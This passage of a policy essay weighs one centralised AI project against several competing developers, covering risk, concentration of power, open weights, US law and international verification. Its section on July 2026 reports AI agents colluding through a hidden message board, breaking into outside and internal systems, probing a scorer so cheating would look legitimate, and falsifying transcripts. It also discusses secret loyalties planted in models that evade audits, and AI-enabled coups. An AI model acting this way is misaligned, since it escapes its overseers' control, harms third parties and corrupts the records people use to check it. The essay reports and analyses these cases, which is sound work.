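One author was more worried about a misaligned AI with no rivals than about one that had to contend with powerful aligned systems. The other argued that one responsible company might be enough to save everyone, because it could find and share a way to align AI, or produce experimental evidence of danger that other companies and governments couldn't ignore. The second author thought these benefits outweigh the danger of extra projects for now and the next few years, but that the balance could easily reverse once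 AI can design world-ending weapons. If that's right, the best number of developers may fall as AI improves.

Regulation helps less than the table might suggest, because a government could regulate a sole developer too. If the same rules halved the sole developer's risk, it would be 2.5 percent, compared with 12 percent for five regulated projects. Regulators would have to cut each project's risk to about 1 percent to bring the total for five independent projects down to 5 percent.

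A sole developer's risk could also be higher than 5 percent. It would have no competitors looking for its faults, and it might settle on an approach to alignment that turned out not to work. It might be racing China. One commenter expected President Trump to put someone in charge who neither understood nor cared about the dangers, and with only one project, no better-run rival could make up for a bad appointment. A sole developer would be worse than five independent projects only if its risk exceeded 23 percent, or 9 percent if the five projects' failures are mostly shared, as in the third row.

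The risk also depends on how many generations of AI each developer trains. A sole developer that trains five generations, each with an independent 5 percent chance of disaster, faces a 23 percent chance overall, the same as five developers that each train one. Closing four of five companies reduces the risk only if the remaining one doesn't make all the attempts the others would have made.

### The break-ins of July 2026

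In the summer of 2026, AI systems at several leading companies broke into other organisations' computers during tests. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they provide some evidence about how well large developers notice their own failures.

The best-documented case is OpenAI's. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) traces it to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. It left the note in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran for its models. OpenAI had not meant these agents to communicate, but others found the store and began using it as a message board. By 26 May, an agent had also found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory.

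People at OpenAI noticed parts of this well before the break-in. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents going online when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June staff traced an alarm from a monitoring tool to the message board, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test, according to Axios. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the store. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and the company resumed testing. OpenAI writes that the leaders of that response didn't know about the message board or didn't grasp its importance.

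By 8 July the agents had a new message board. They were now working on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. On 11 July agents began running their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and its staff removed the attacker and rebuilt the affected machines. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the attack public on 16 July, when the company still didn't know whose model was responsible. Its staff had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but those models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines.

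OpenAI only realised on 20 July that its own agents were to blame, nine days after they had got into the servers. A security alert the day before had led it to investigate, and it had found Hugging Face credentials among what its agents had collected. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel these credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so because someone had used them in the attack. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. By then its agents had also broken into some of its internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security-monitoring tool.

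OpenAI then invited two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that many agents could already produce the answers to the test, and that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that cheating would look legitimate. In July, OpenAI (2026) had instead said that the models broke in to get the solutions.

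About 7 percent of the transcripts examined contained small falsifications, in which the agent recorded a different command from the one it ran. The agents whose reasoning was read were trying to fool the scorer, not people. This is still worrying because people use the same transcripts to check what agents have done.

Other companies besides OpenAI have had similar problems. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). According to Axios, Meta also admitted that a model had hacked real systems during testing.

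### Fewer attempts or more observers?

Supporters of centralisation can take these incidents as a reason to allow fewer AI developers. OpenAI had enormous resources, a security team and several warnings, but it still lost track of its own agents for weeks. A smaller company might do worse. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, so many more developers may be in a position to make the same mistake.

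But the causes that OpenAI identifies have little to do with how many competitors it had. Its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. Its agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, and the test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A sole developer could train its models in the same way, and would also want to test them without safeguards. Staff might have stopped the test in June if the company had been under less pressure, but OpenAI doesn't say so in its account. One team's knowledge clearly failed to reach another, and merging five companies into one very large organisation could make that more likely.

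The incidents are also relevant to the urn analogy. Three companies had similar failures within a few months, which suggests that the failures have common causes and are far from independent. That would make the difference in risk between one project and five smaller. It is also a reason to think that each project, including a sole one, is riskier than people had assumed.

Opponents of centralisation can point out that an outsider caught the failure. Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and told the public before OpenAI knew of its own involvement. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in a statement that OpenAI published that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". He has an interest in saying this because he runs a platform for sharing open models, but his company's role in the affair supports him. Hugging Face's response is also a small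 piece of evidence that defenders can contain a misbehaving AI system, at least at present levels of capability. OpenAI would probably have found out within days anyway, since it came across the credentials in its own investigation.

However, neither Hugging Face nor the two research organisations train frontier models. It helped that independent people had the skill to investigate and the freedom to publish, and in principle a country could have such people with one frontier developer or with five. Hadshar and Davidson worry that a single project would leave fewer outsiders with enough expertise to expose what it did wrong. Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, so rival developers may also have encouraged each other to be open, but the timing alone doesn't prove that one disclosure led to the other.

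Even with several developers, outsiders saw only what OpenAI let them see. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, unpaid, and OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted anything important that it removed. OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded the earlier warnings and the later break-in at OpenAI itself.

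METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, to examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. These could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter under the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted the law to compel companies to cooperate after serious incidents and give investigators the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes in the US. A government could impose this requirement on five companies as easily as on one. If it ran the only project itself, it would have to open its own work to investigators, and it could classify their findings.

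## What would concentrating AI development do to political and economic power?

A single AI project would have more power than any of the companies it replaced, and fewer people would be able to restrain it. In their Forethought paper, Hadshar and Davidson argue that the project would take over the chips, staff and money now divided among several companies. It would also lose the competitors that have a reason to look for its faults.

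Competition also makes companies share their best models soon and at a reasonable price, because customers can otherwise go to a close rival. A sole developer could keep its best model for itself and sell an older one. Hadshar and Davidson expect future systems to let people shape their lives on an unprecedented scale, so anyone without access would be much weaker relative to the project. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on companies' private use of their own models, mentions intelligence analysis and advanced cyberweapons as abilities a company might acquire through such use. States already have these abilities, but democratic states answer to voters and courts.

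A single project would probably also grow closer to its government. Washington is likely to work with AI developers in any case, but the President could give one project more attention than each of five companies. The project would gain resources unrelated to AI, and the government would become less independent of the project it was supposed to supervise. Public shareholdings would add a financial tie, though the Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) calls government stakes in AI corporations "fundamentally unworkable".

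Hadshar and Davidson also think a single project could more easily build secret loyalties into its models, because fewer independent experts could expose them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested how hard such loyalties are to find by planting narrow ones in models of three sizes. The researchers then tried a range of auditing methods that examine only a model's inputs and outputs, giving auditors five levels of help. Detection improved when auditors knew whom the model served, but it stayed low overall. Checking the training data worked much better and reliably identified the examples that planted the loyalty.

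Hidden loyalties look hard to find, but a company normally sees a competitor's model only from the outside, so having four rivals may help less than Hadshar and Davidson suppose. People who can inspect the training data are best placed to catch a planted loyalty, and a law could give inspectors that access whether there was one developer or five. Rivals still help in another way, because a government that distrusts one company's model can switch to another's.

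Some people would object to a single project even if its leaders never abused their position. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people who depend on someone else's goodwill are unfree, however kindly they are treated. On that view, even a benevolent monopoly would make everyone outside it less free.

### From a technical lead to a seizure of power

A traditional coup needs many people, including soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep offices running, and any of them might refuse or warn someone. *AI Behind Closed Doors* points out that a small group with very advanced AI could do without most of these people. In its hypothetical example, a company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted, unsupervised access to the company's next system, and some of them gradually begin to use it to gain power for themselves.

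*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a longer study of this danger by Davidson and colleagues, lists hard-to-detect secret loyalties in AI systems among the risk factors. Coup plotters might control an AI workforce far more capable than anyone else's. Or the government might already rely on AI systems in its offices and armed forces that secretly serve the plotters. According to Hadshar and Davidson, a single project would make both routes easier, because no competitor would push it to sell its best systems and the plotters would have fewer independent centres of power to overcome.

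Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, thinks something similar could happen even if several companies were competing at the start. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) first argues that software developers, auditors and armies will increasingly need AI to protect people from other AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. This dependence is tolerable while several companies sell systems of about the same quality, and the leading American companies have been within a few months of each other for the past couple of years.

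A lead of a few months could matter much more once AI does most of the research. Suppose the leading company reaches this point three months before its nearest rival, and its research then becomes ten times faster. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader will have made as much progress as it would previously have made in 30 months. If its research had only doubled in speed, the lead would be equivalent to six months.

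In the more extreme case, nobody else's AI might be good enough to defend against the leading company's. The government would then have to buy AI from that company to defend itself against the company. If the company had trained its AI to obey the chief executive, Cotra writes, the effect would be like having foreign double agents run the whole government. Or the company could keep the system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

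*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a reasonable test for arguments like this one. Concentrated power isn't in itself a catastrophe, so anyone who predicts one should explain how the power becomes harmful and why nobody can correct it. Cotra answers both parts by arguing that the institutions that would normally correct a company would depend on its AI. Her answer is less convincing for the period before that dependence is complete. A company needs electricity, chips and buildings, which a government can seize, and weapons have to be manufactured somewhere. A coup of this kind therefore seems to require either very fast progress or officials who notice too late.

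One reader replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely. The executive branch might then decide what values the leading systems had and which models were released. Fear of a company becoming too powerful can lead people to support a government project like this, which would remove the threat from the company's chief executive but could let the President or a few officials take power in much the same way.

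Using AI in place of human conspirators also makes loss of control more likely. People who seize power with the help of AI systems must trust those systems with weapons and administration, and they have pushed aside many of the humans who might have noticed a problem. If the systems had goals of their own, the plotters might soon lose power.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that governments worried about misuse might turn to intense surveillance and keep AI in the hands of "a trusted minority", and that this concentration of power could be irreversible. The minority's moral beliefs might become permanent too. If someone had built such AI systems in the 1960s, the systems would have absorbed prejudices that many people then considered acceptable.

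Cotra doubts that anyone could keep several companies precisely level with each other as a protection, and a closer race would leave less time to make AI safe. She prefers two other measures. The first would require companies to sell any model they use internally. The second would require them to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls that make it difficult for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them to do otherwise. A third party would have to check that companies did both.

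Under her first measure, a company that thought a model was too dangerous to sell couldn't use it for safety research either, unless the rule made an exception. A company that wanted power would try to qualify for that exception. Hidden loyalties are hard to find, so the third party in her second measure would need access to the training data.

### Licences, costs and who writes the rules

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made an economic version of the argument in July 2023. His essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) was a reply to *Frontier AI Regulation*, the licensing proposal published that month. He argued that nobody can make a general-purpose model impossible to misuse, any more than they could a computer or a pen, so a regulator that insists on safety will have to keep the model itself away from the public and let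 people use only a restricted service.

Employees of the licensed companies would still have the full model. They could fine-tune it, study its weights and use it to build the next model, so their lead would grow. People who wanted money or power would try to steal the weights or get a job with access to them. Howard thought the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world, since it would decide who could build the most powerful technology. Companies would have a strong incentive to influence it.

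Compliance costs could also reduce competition without such intrigue. Suppose that the required tests, security and paperwork cost $50 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up that takes in $100 million. Besides the subsidies that Anderljung and colleagues suggested, one remedy is to apply the rules only to very large training runs, since a company that can afford one can probably afford the audits. This would spare most start-ups but still raise costs for a company trying to catch up with the leaders.

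Critics made the same complaint about Amodei's call in September 2026 to pace frontier development. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the burdens would "strangle new companies in the cradle" and benefit Anthropic. It also objects to the choice of evaluators, and says that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as one. The magazine is plainly hostile to Amodei, but an evaluator with a contract that large has a reason to keep its client happy, whatever the client's motives.

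The rules the US adopted have a different fault. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" accord at the White House. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) objects that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. If the companies shaped this accord, they got light rules for themselves, not the heavy rules Howard feared would keep others out. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* adds that the White House's new framework for reviewing models before release reportedly covers only the most powerful closed systems. That burdens the incumbents but not their open-weight competitors.

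Howard's warning remains largely untested, because the US never introduced the licences he opposed. Power over AI has become concentrated anyway. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), three providers account for roughly 88 percent of US businesses' use of AI models through APIs, the connections that let a company's own software use a model. The article's writer works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models, and so has an interest in making dependence on the big providers look dangerous. But if the figure is roughly right, a few suppliers can still dominate a market without licences.

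The cost of training is probably part of the reason. Howard guessed that GPT-4 had cost about $100 million, which he thought thousands of companies and most governments could afford. A leading system now costs hundreds of millions. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a financial crash could reduce the number of suppliers further. He compares AI with the railways and expects the dominant companies to absorb their failing rivals unless regulators act first.

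Hadshar and Davidson doubt that rising costs would leave only one company. Suppose a frontier model cost $1 billion to train and brought in $3 billion. Two companies that split the revenue would each get $1.5 billion and still cover their costs, so a second company would have a reason to enter, though competition might push prices down and leave less to split. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies. These are reasons to expect a few large developers by default, so a government that merged them would still change the industry a lot.

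Since 2023, open-weight models have come within months of the best closed ones, which suggests Howard was too pessimistic about public access. He wrote that year that the best open models were about as good as the cheaper commercial ones, and he feared that regulation would confine most people to narrow services.

The break-ins of July 2026 are more awkward for Howard. He had argued that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before OpenAI had released the most capable model involved. One could defend his wording by counting a test as a use. But to prevent a repeat, the rules he preferred, which focus on risky applications and connections to sensitive infrastructure, would have to cover what companies do inside their own laboratories.

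### Could rules restrain a single project?

Someone who wants a single project for safety reasons can accept most of these worries and reply that the project should have a good constitution. In the version Hadshar and Davidson describe, the project would share its models with companies that sell access to them, and would publish the models' capabilities and its own risk assessments. The law would limit the project's integration with the government and could forbid it to make money, buy advertisements, invest in the media or lobby politicians.

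They think these measures would help, but that real competitors would restrain the project more reliably. A company that shares its models to keep its customers will go on sharing as long as it has rivals, but a monopoly that shares because of a rule can stop if its leaders persuade the government to change the rule or become powerful enough to ignore it. Hadshar and Davidson haven't seen a plan that convincingly explains what would stop a project from doing this once it had enormous power. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause suggests that even a developer without that much power may not keep its promises about AI for long.

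Competition depends on policy too. A government can approve a merger with little scrutiny, and three companies can collude. But someone has to act to remove a competitor, and the competitor will object, whereas a monopoly's obligation to be transparent can lapse because nobody enforces it. Outsiders may be slow to notice because they no longer receive the information.

Rules might work better on a leader that still had rivals. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a government could require the leading developer to sell cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods). If effective compute were growing tenfold a year, rivals would never start more than about a year behind. They think measures like these could make it very unlikely that one developer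 gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, although the leader would still be hugely powerful.

They also expect the quality of either arrangement to matter more than the number of projects. A carefully designed single project could be safer than five companies under incompetent regulation. However, the same government would design the project or regulate the companies, so a government that could be trusted with the project could probably manage the regulation too.

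### Do open-weight models spread power?

Letting anyone download powerful models might seem to prevent any company or government from monopolising AI. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) argues this for AGI, assuming developers can make AI do what its user wants. If one company had the only such system, everyone else would depend on that company's goals. If everyone had one, regulators could use theirs to watch corporations, consumers could use theirs to protect themselves, and each group would keep the others in check.

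Open-weight models do give people some independence today. The owner of a closed model can raise its price or withdraw it, and customers who depended on Anthropic's models had to find alternatives when those models became unavailable in June 2026. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that a hospital runs on its own machines. Hugging Face also benefited from this independence when it used an open-weight model to analyse the July attack.

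In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) doubts that open models really shift power. He compares them with open operating systems. People have been able to use free alternatives for decades, yet Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate. He also thinks that openness reduces safety.

Howard draws the opposite lesson from the same history. He points out that nearly every website runs on open-source software, usually on the Linux operating system. Both of them are right about the facts. Linux made it much cheaper to start an internet company, and it let programmers everywhere study and improve the software. But a handful of companies still came to dominate the internet, including several that run enormous data centres on Linux, because they controlled the other resources that internet companies need.

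Compute is the scarcest of those ingredients for AI. Truthout notes that Nvidia leads the market for advanced AI chips, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead in cloud computing. Individuals can run small models at home, but serving a large one to millions of people takes data centres, private data and specialists. Every downloaded model also needs a chip to run on, as NDTV observes, and most of those chips are Nvidia's. This helps explain why Nvidia backed the July 2026 industry letter supporting open weights. Meta makes its money from advertising, so it loses little by giving models away and can undercut rivals that charge for theirs.

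Closed developers also seem to receive most of the money. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, reports figures from Vercel, whose AI Gateway lets software developers use hundreds of models. Open-weight models processed 7 percent of the text on this service at the end of 2025 and more than 71 percent by September 2026, but accounted for only about 23 percent of estimated spending. One platform can't represent the whole market, but if the pattern is general, closed developers are still collecting most of the revenue that pays for the next round of training.

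Even if good models became free and interchangeable, companies could dominate the services built on them. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, von Thun (2026) expects this to happen with personal agents, which can send emails, book tables and buy things for their users. An agent that knows someone's preferences and has access to their bank and calendar is much harder to leave than a chatbot. Google already bundles its Gemini agent with its search engine and Android, and Meta does the same with its own agent on WhatsApp and Instagram. Von Thun wants competition rules and a requirement that agents work with rival services, neither of which depends on whether the underlying model is open.

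The developer of an open-weight model also decides what to release and when. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) calls this infrastructural power, and adds that developers choose which values to train into a model before anyone can download it. Meta, for example, built its reputation among programmers on the downloadable Llama models, then launched its flagship Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. In August it released a smaller open-weight model and promised to release Spark's weights too. People outside Meta had little say in these decisions, although they can keep and modify whatever Meta has already released.

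How well open weights protect against a coup depends on the speed of progress. If AI improves gradually, a public model that is a few months behind will be nearly as good as the best private one, and people can use it to defend themselves. In Cotra's scenario of very rapid progress, the same delay would leave the public model far weaker than the leading company's newest one, which the company could decline to release.

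Whether outsiders can detect a secret loyalty depends partly on whether the model is open-weight or fully open-source. They can inspect an open-weight model's internals, which gives them more to work with than the auditors had in the experiment on planted loyalties. But only checking the training data worked reliably, and most open-weight releases don't include that data. Fully open-source releases do, but a dishonest developer could leave out the incriminating examples. To be sure, someone would have to repeat the training, which few organisations could afford for a frontier model.

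Aguirre would rather spread the benefits and control of AI by other means. He suggests public or non-profit developers, payment for the people whose work goes into training data, and public funds that hold shares in AI companies, as Sanders later proposed. He also wants AI assistants to have a legal duty to put their users' interests ahead of the provider's, similar to a lawyer's duty to a client. Several of these ideas would work with closed models. But he assumes governments have first prevented anyone from building superintelligence, because he thinks measures like these couldn't counter the power of whoever controlled it.

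## What stands in the way of a centralised AI project?

To run the only frontier project in the United States, the government would need the weights of the best existing models, a very large amount of compute, people who know how to train models, and a way to stop everyone else from training.

The weights would be the easiest to get, since a company could copy them for the government within hours. But they would be out of date within about a year, and the government would need staff and chips to train new models.

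### Staff and chips

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (jhallard, 2026), written by a former technical employee of a frontier AI company, assumes that a determined government can change any law that gets in its way. Preserving the company's value after the takeover is harder. A steel foundry that changes hands still has its furnaces, but much of an AI company's value is in what its researchers know, and they can resign. Some are foreign citizens who might not get clearance for secret work, and others are rich enough to stop working. The government's best answer is probably that researchers would have nowhere else in the country to work on frontier models.

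That answer depends on there being no other frontier developers. The government might achieve this by monopolising compute instead of banning other developers. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests doing so with the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The companies would remain privately owned. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

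Suppose a frontier training run needs 100,000 chips and American data centres contain five million. A government that tried to prevent other frontier runs by buying chips would need about 4.9 million of them, so that nobody else could buy or rent 100,000. Most of those chips would have been running services for ordinary customers. It would be far cheaper to leave the chips where they were and limit how many their owners could use for one training run. But regulating how companies use their own property needs clearer legal authority than buying it does.

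### What American law allows

The simplest legal route is a contract, which a company can refuse. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that all his department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use", and on 24 February he threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if Anthropic didn't agree.

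The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that the Act's powers vary greatly in strength. The government can certainly have its orders filled first for a product that a company already sells, and it regularly does. The Act also lets the president compel companies to accept contracts and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. The government used this allocation power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War but has hardly used it since, so nobody knows how broadly courts would interpret it.

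The government's legal position depends largely on whether it wants an existing product or a new one. Rozenshtein thinks courts could rule either way on the demand for Claude without contractual restrictions, though the Act's broad wording may favour the government. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because retraining looks like making a new product and the Act doesn't clearly require a company to make one. Courts are also sceptical when officials claim vast powers under ambiguous laws, as the Supreme Court was when it struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. Forced retraining might also violate Anthropic's freedom of speech, if courts regard decisions about training as editorial choices.

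A centralised project would require much more of companies than Hegseth demanded, because they would have to stop training their own frontier models. Of the Act's provisions, the allocation power comes closest to permitting this. Other statutes look less promising. Lawfare quickly dismissed both the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act as grounds for a president to make companies submit their models for vetting, which is a much milder demand.

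The Defense Production Act is reputed to grant more power than its text does. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recalls that during the pandemic the mere mention of the Act made some people think of it as a way to "nationalize" industry. That reputation can be useful to a government. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if threatening to use the Act changed Anthropic's behaviour. The threat apparently failed, since the Pentagon had blacklisted the company by April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026). The Act was due to expire in September 2026, but Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reported that Trump was still using it for oil in late October.

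A president who wanted to seize AI companies outright would face a Supreme Court precedent from the Korean War. In 1952 President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Court ruled that he couldn't do this without authority from Congress. Congress could pass a law to nationalise AI companies, but the Constitution would then require the government to compensate their owners fairly.

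### Price and politics

The compensation would be enormous. Anthropic alone was worth $380 billion in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). That is 38 times the $10 billion the government paid for its stake in Intel, and a buyer would probably have to pay more now. Google DeepMind would be more awkward to buy because it belongs to a company with many other businesses.

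Senator Sanders's bill would avoid the cost of buying the companies. The government would take half of each one without payment through a "mandated equity transfer", according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes in AI*. The companies would surely argue in court that this was confiscation and not a tax. Alternatively, a purchase might pay for itself. Dolan notes that the government's Intel stake had grown to about $50 billion by June 2026. However, one stake bought before a boom is weak evidence about half an industry, and Dolan adds that state ownership might deter private investors and leave taxpayers with the losses.

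The largest political obstacle in late 2026 is President Trump. He has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported. The White House Accord of September is consistent with this position, since it is voluntary and lets every company keep training its own models.

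Trump objects to slowing AI down, but he has been quite willing to interfere with companies in other ways. His administration made the government the largest shareholder in Intel and in the rare-earths miner MP Materials, and he told defence contractors to stop buying back their shares and to limit their chief executives' pay. A project presented as a way to beat China might therefore appeal to him more than one presented as a precaution.

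The President's opponents may not support a national project either. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence, and said that this couldn't wait until 2027. People who want nobody to build such systems may be reluctant to pay the government to do it. Many who want them built quickly would rather leave the work to companies.

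Adam Thierer argues in his article for the R Street Institute that competition is how people find out which ideas work, and that under nationalisation officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. He would rather deal with AI's problems through broad-based taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

People who want a single project for safety can reasonably reply that they want to delay the discovery of the quickest way to more capable AI. Companies could also still compete to build products with the project's models. Thierer's argument is stronger for safety research, where a single project might bet on the wrong approach. Hastings-Woodhouse would give each approach its own team for this reason, though those teams would all still depend on the same leaders for money and compute.

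Some people in the industry are less hostile to the idea than Thierer. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports that Sam Altman said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current path.

### How a government project could stop itself

Even if Congress passed a law and found the money, the project would need a way to stop when its work became too dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse's design has the most detail on this, though it is not an argument for or against centralising.

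Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by going to a single designated person, and the halt would need approval from increasingly senior people the longer it lasted. The designated person would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The President could also order a halt. Giving junior staff this power would make sabotage easier, but a saboteur could stop work only briefly without senior approval.

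Urgent warnings would travel through a system like CRITIC, which American officials use to alert the President to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. OpenAI would have benefited from a similar system in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

A board of technical experts, with binding powers from Congress, would decide whether each model could go on to its next stage. Staff would need the board's permission before pre-training, after pre-training, before using the model inside the project, and whenever they wanted to give it more access or compute. Each time, they would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk was acceptably low, and get the approval of a supermajority of the board.

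With no American rivals, the project could set one threshold for stopping and keep to it. But Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. The board's ability to keep ordering pauses might depend on whether the President could dismiss its members.

### Control without a merger

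A government could avoid much of this by controlling several companies while leaving them separate. One commenter on Hadshar and Davidson's paper thought the US government would very likely take control of AGI projects before they transformed the world, but wouldn't merge them, because it has many legal ways to pressure companies it doesn't own.

Kalash also considers outright seizure unlikely in most democracies, and expects governments to gain influence through shares, contracts, compute allocation and national security vetoes. As a small example, India's government reportedly might take a stake in Sarvam AI, a leading Indian developer, in return for the public support the company receives.

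Governments are likely to find informal influence over separate companies attractive because it costs little and the staff keep their employers. But it lacks some of what people want from centralisation, since the companies would keep racing each other unless officials used their influence to slow them down, and there would still be several sets of weights to guard. It is also not obviously safer for democracy. A president with an informal veto over five companies might have nearly as much power as one with a single project, and neither Congress nor the public would have agreed to the arrangement.

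### The Baruch Plan and CERN

An international project would need the consent of governments that don't trust each other. People who propose one often compare it to CERN, but a project with a monopoly on frontier AI would have at least as much in common with the Baruch Plan, the failed 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy.

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented the United Nations with a plan to control atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with the uranium mines, and inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working.

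The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first, and it rejected both the inspections and the loss of its veto. A UN commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the UN never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The twelve European countries that founded CERN in 1954 asked much less of one another than a centralised AI project would ask of its members. Members pay according to their national income, and the laboratory does no military work and publishes its results. Members can keep their own physics laboratories and can leave. CERN doesn't need inspectors, because its members haven't promised to refrain from anything.

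Governments could probably set up a laboratory for AI safety research on CERN's terms. A project meant to be the world's only frontier developer would also need the hardest parts of Baruch's plan: a ban on work outside the project, inspections, and penalties that a powerful country couldn't block. It would face the same quarrel over who moves first. The United States, which is ahead, would want to see the controls working before it shared its best models, while China would want access before it gave up its own developers. Both countries have leading developers to give up, so a bargain might be less one-sided than in 1946. But a country only a few months behind may prefer to try to catch up.

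### What the United States and China would have to check

Each government would need to know where the other's large collections of chips were, what those chips were doing, and whether any had been left off the list. How hard this would be depends greatly on where the limit is set.

An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 percent of that during training. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A run of that size would take 100,000 H100s about a month. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw roughly 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide. The MAGIC plan and MIRI's draft treaty both set their limit at 10²⁴ operations, one hundredth of the reporting threshold. A thousand H100s could reach that in a month on about 1.4 megawatts, as much as many ordinary buildings use.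 A lower limit would do more to reassure people worried about loss of control, but it would also be harder to enforce.

Even after finding the chips, inspectors would have to tell whether they were being used to train models or serve customers, since data centres use the same kinds of chip for both. They would have to do this without learning commercial or military secrets. A developer might also split one training run among several sites. Model weights would be harder to account for than uranium because they can be copied. Either country could keep a secret copy of the joint project's model and start from there if the agreement collapsed.

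Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a dedicated research programme on verification, which might include controls built into chips. Chinese chips would need these controls too. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy as it tried to develop its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. As China makes more of its own chips, the United States can learn less about China's supply from American sales records.

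### How far the US-China dialogue has got

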